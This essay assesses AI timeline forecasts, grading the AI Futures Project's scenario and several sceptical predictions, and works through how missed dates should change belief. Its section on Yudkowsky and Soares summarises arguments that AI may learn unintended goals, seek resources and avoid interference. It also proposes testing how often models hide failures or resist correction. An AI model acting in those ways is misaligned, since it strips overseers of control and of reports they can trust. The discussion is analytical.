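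After the METR report, all the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody slowed development substantially. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached their dates in several ways.

| Method | When it puts a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
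| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because most of these methods rely on one company's recent record. In August the forecasters took the similar dates from their three methods as a somewhat encouraging sign, but within three months the evidence surprised them all.

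### Right about coding, wrong about China

The authors graded the form of the scenario as well as its pace.

| In the scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| AI assistants for everyday errands struggle to find users in 2025, while coding agents begin to change programming | Both broadly right |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was at most about two months in early 2026 |
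| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | Right, and the authors call this part "very on-point" |
| By mid-2026 China has merged its AI projects and put a priority on acquiring computing power | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Doubtful, as Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents |

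The AI Futures Project considers the mid-2026 section more of a miss and admits that its authors aren't experts on China. Its worst quantitative error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey it chose for grading.

Most of the misses concern what people and governments would do, while the description of coding was largely accurate. We would expect this pattern if the mechanism is technical, because computing power and algorithms don't determine whether Beijing reorganises its companies. The miss on China matters for the rest of the story, in which a centralised Chinese project steals the leading model and fear of losing the race discourages Americans from slowing down. Events could still go that way, but the accurate forecast about coding is no reason to expect them to.

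Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, shows a similar pattern. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight of its major predictions and finds three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about form.

### Updating or sliding?

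The dates in these forecasts have moved several times, so a sceptic may suspect that the forecasters are postponing them to avoid being proved wrong. The table gives their median dates for AGI.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

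In November 2026 the authors gave AGI before 2028 a chance of 35% to 65%.

Part of this record looks like a sliding date. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. During 2025 and the following January he moved it four times, always later. However, the median of a forecaster who believes in a constant hazard will also stay equally far away, so this alone doesn't prove bad faith.

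The later revisions are better evidence of honest updating. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's medians for automated coding earlier by more than a year, citing better time-horizon data, results for new models and rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's coding agent. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, then moved again in August, to November 2027. A forecaster protecting a failed date has no reason to move it earlier, because the new date can fail sooner. The group also published its reasons and probabilities each time and left the old forecasts on its website, unlike the defenders of the 2011 recession call. It told readers in advance that it might become less confident if timelines seemed to lengthen, because it expected the uncertainty to spread over more years.

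Not all the reasons were equally good. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been sound judgement, but nobody could have predicted it from a rule, and such a change can shift the forecast date by a year.

Others have moved the same way. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the year's progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later raised the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence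 by 2030. These people's views aren't independent evidence, because they read the same reports and one another's posts, and Kokotajlo has said that he partly defers to Greenblatt and Lifland.

The record also lets us grade the forecasts fairly later. If AGI arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast will score better than the one he made nine months later. If it arrives in 2031, the later forecast will probably score better. We should score him on the probability he gave each year, whatever the scenario's title. The November update's statement that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all" doesn't affect those scores.

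### As fast as technically feasible

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This had been unclear, because supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for political delays, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed none. The earlier medians are therefore harder to grade than they look, because nobody can say exactly which conditions they applied to.

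The condition may soon matter. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the step but wanted a full pause.

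If every company stopped training new models for two years, the forecasts for 2027 would no longer apply, just as an engineer's forecast about a bridge no longer applies once the city repairs it. Smaller delays are harder to judge. The November forecasts exclude a "substantial" deliberate slowdown without giving a number, so forecasters could blame almost any pause for a miss. One remedy is to publish an estimate of each slowdown's effect when it begins and extend the deadline by that amount. The AI Futures Project has in effect done this for Anthropic's pause. Its median estimate is that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, so it could hardly use the pause to explain a miss of a year.

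Voiding forecasts could also distort the record. Companies and governments are most likely to slow down when AI looks close to something dangerous, so the voided forecasts may be the ones nearest to coming true. Because the authors campaign for a pause, their success would also prevent their forecast from being tested. To claim they had been right, they would need evidence like that for ozone, showing that the pause reduced training and that this slowed progress.

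### An endpoint without a date

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, without predicting a date, that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone on earth will die. They hold that an endpoint can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without being able to predict where each molecule will go. Likewise, a weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win, but not how.

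At its best, this argument is based on mechanisms that lead to the same outcome by many paths. Training rewards AI systems for results, so a system can learn goals that its developers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, and a system far more capable than people could probably get both. If each step holds however AI develops, the order of events and the companies involved don't affect the outcome. Refusing to give a date may also be the honest choice, since none of these steps implies one. Lifland reasons similarly about form. He doubts the details of his own scenario, but thinks the outcome is overdetermined once everyone defers to AIs whose goals differ from ours.

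The objection is that hardly anything could refute the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone in time to matter. Years without a catastrophe don't count against it until somebody builds superintelligence. After that, people's survival would refute it, but nobody would be left to check it if it were true. The comparisons with melting ice and losing to a chess computer also rely on outcomes people have seen many times, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. And something may offset a real push in one direction, as with carbon dioxide and the oceans. For example, methods of controlling AI might improve as fast as AI does.

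Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of this by assessing each step of their argument separately. They could give probabilities for how often more capable models will hide failures or resist correction, in tests the models can't recognise as tests. If those rates fell steadily over several generations of models, the argument would lose support even before anyone built superintelligence. A claim without a date may still justify precautions that don't depend on timing, but a government can't use it to decide whether a pause should last one year or thirty.

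### Sceptics with deadlines

The same distinction applies to forecasts that AI will disappoint. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data, produces statistical skill without real comprehension. He also argued that the gains from larger models might already be running out, and that progress would need hybrid systems that combine deep learning with the symbol manipulation used in ordinary computer programs.

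He was partly right about the cause, since systems stayed unreliable for years. The AI Futures Project's review found that the agents of 2025 were still impressive in theory but often failed in practice. But he was wrong about the direction and the date. Four months after his article, Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, one of math problems and one of exam questions. By late 2026, AI had moved from short programming tasks to very large ones, and Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before.

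Marcus has a better case on form. Companies made progress by training models by trial and error on long tasks and giving them tools for running code, as well as by making the same networks larger. A defender could call the results hybrids and say that pure deep learning did hit a wall, which developers got past by adding other methods. That defence would be more convincing if the article had stated how much progress hybrids could make, or which results would show that pure deep learning had kept improving.

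*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has held up better, partly because it makes a different claim. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the spread of their use. They expect large economic effects to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, as they did when factories switched from steam to electricity.

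The evidence so far varies by the kind of work. Assistants for everyday tasks struggled to find users in 2025, as slow diffusion predicts. But sales of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, grew to an annual rate of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Programmers can often check AI's work by running it, and they face little regulation, so the mechanism that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is weak in programming. It should be stronger in hospitals and courts. Rapid research inside AI companies therefore doesn't refute them unless the resulting systems soon spread through the rest of the economy. Their claim covers decades, so most of it remains untested.

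*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes a sceptical forecast with a near deadline. It predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" or have fully automated AI research, and that people will still speak of superintelligence as something in the future. The writer made the forecast public because he felt that gloating wouldn't count otherwise. The second and third predictions are still open. The first is already in doubt because AI's contribution to its own development is now visible in the pace of progress, though he could dispute what "meaningfully" requires.

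Redwood Research, an AI safety group, shows how to reject a date without rejecting the mechanism. Anthropic had forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first worked out a testable definition, then gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. The date is now months away. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, Redwood will deserve some credit, as will everyone else who gave the forecast a low probability.

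In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader group when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a similar milestone before 2028 at up to 65%.

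The gap exists partly because the forecasts assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project excludes deliberate slowdowns, while the panel's question did not assume development at full speed. The panel also answered before METR's report. Even so, a gap of about two decades must reflect real disagreement about how quickly automated research leads to AI that can do everything else.

By the end of 2027 there will be some evidence about who is right. Suppose an observer gives equal credence to a forecast with a 50% chance of AGI by then and another with a 3% chance, an invented figure for someone who expects it around 2050. If AGI arrives, credence in the early forecast should rise to 94%. If it doesn't, and nobody has slowed development, credence should fall to 34%. That would count against the early forecast without refuting it, because it also gave a 50% chance to a later date.

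### What a missed date would change

If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, a forecast that put it in that year will have been wrong about the date. How much this should weaken belief in the mechanism depends on how strongly the mechanism implied the date. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that AI speeds up its own development enough to matter, and that the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if it does not. The table shows how sure of the mechanism the observer should be after a miss.

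| Chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 if the mechanism is strong | Belief in the mechanism after a miss |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 78% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 90% | 31% |

If the predicted development doesn't happen by the end of 2027, someone who said that the mechanism made 2027 almost certain should revise their view much more than someone who called 2027 plausible. If both wrote down their probabilities beforehand, neither can later claim to have held the other's view.

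An observer can still believe in the mechanism after a forecast misses its date, but that belief doesn't provide a new date. The reasons for thinking that AI speeds up research are compatible with both 2029 and 2040. Moving the forecast to 2029 requires more information, such as a measured growth rate, a threshold and an explanation for the delay. The pace ratio provides part of this, but only while the ratio holds.

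Faster progress also leaves open what the resulting systems can do outside AI research. METR's report is about automating that research, and Tadepalli points out that sceptics mostly doubt the next step. They expect AI that excels at AI research to hit bottlenecks elsewhere, such as in collecting data on other kinds of work, and the report gives them no reason to change their minds. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound that far is disputed.

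Capability also doesn't determine how much harm AI will do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A forecaster who treated crossing the threshold and becoming dangerous as one event could not have made both judgments.
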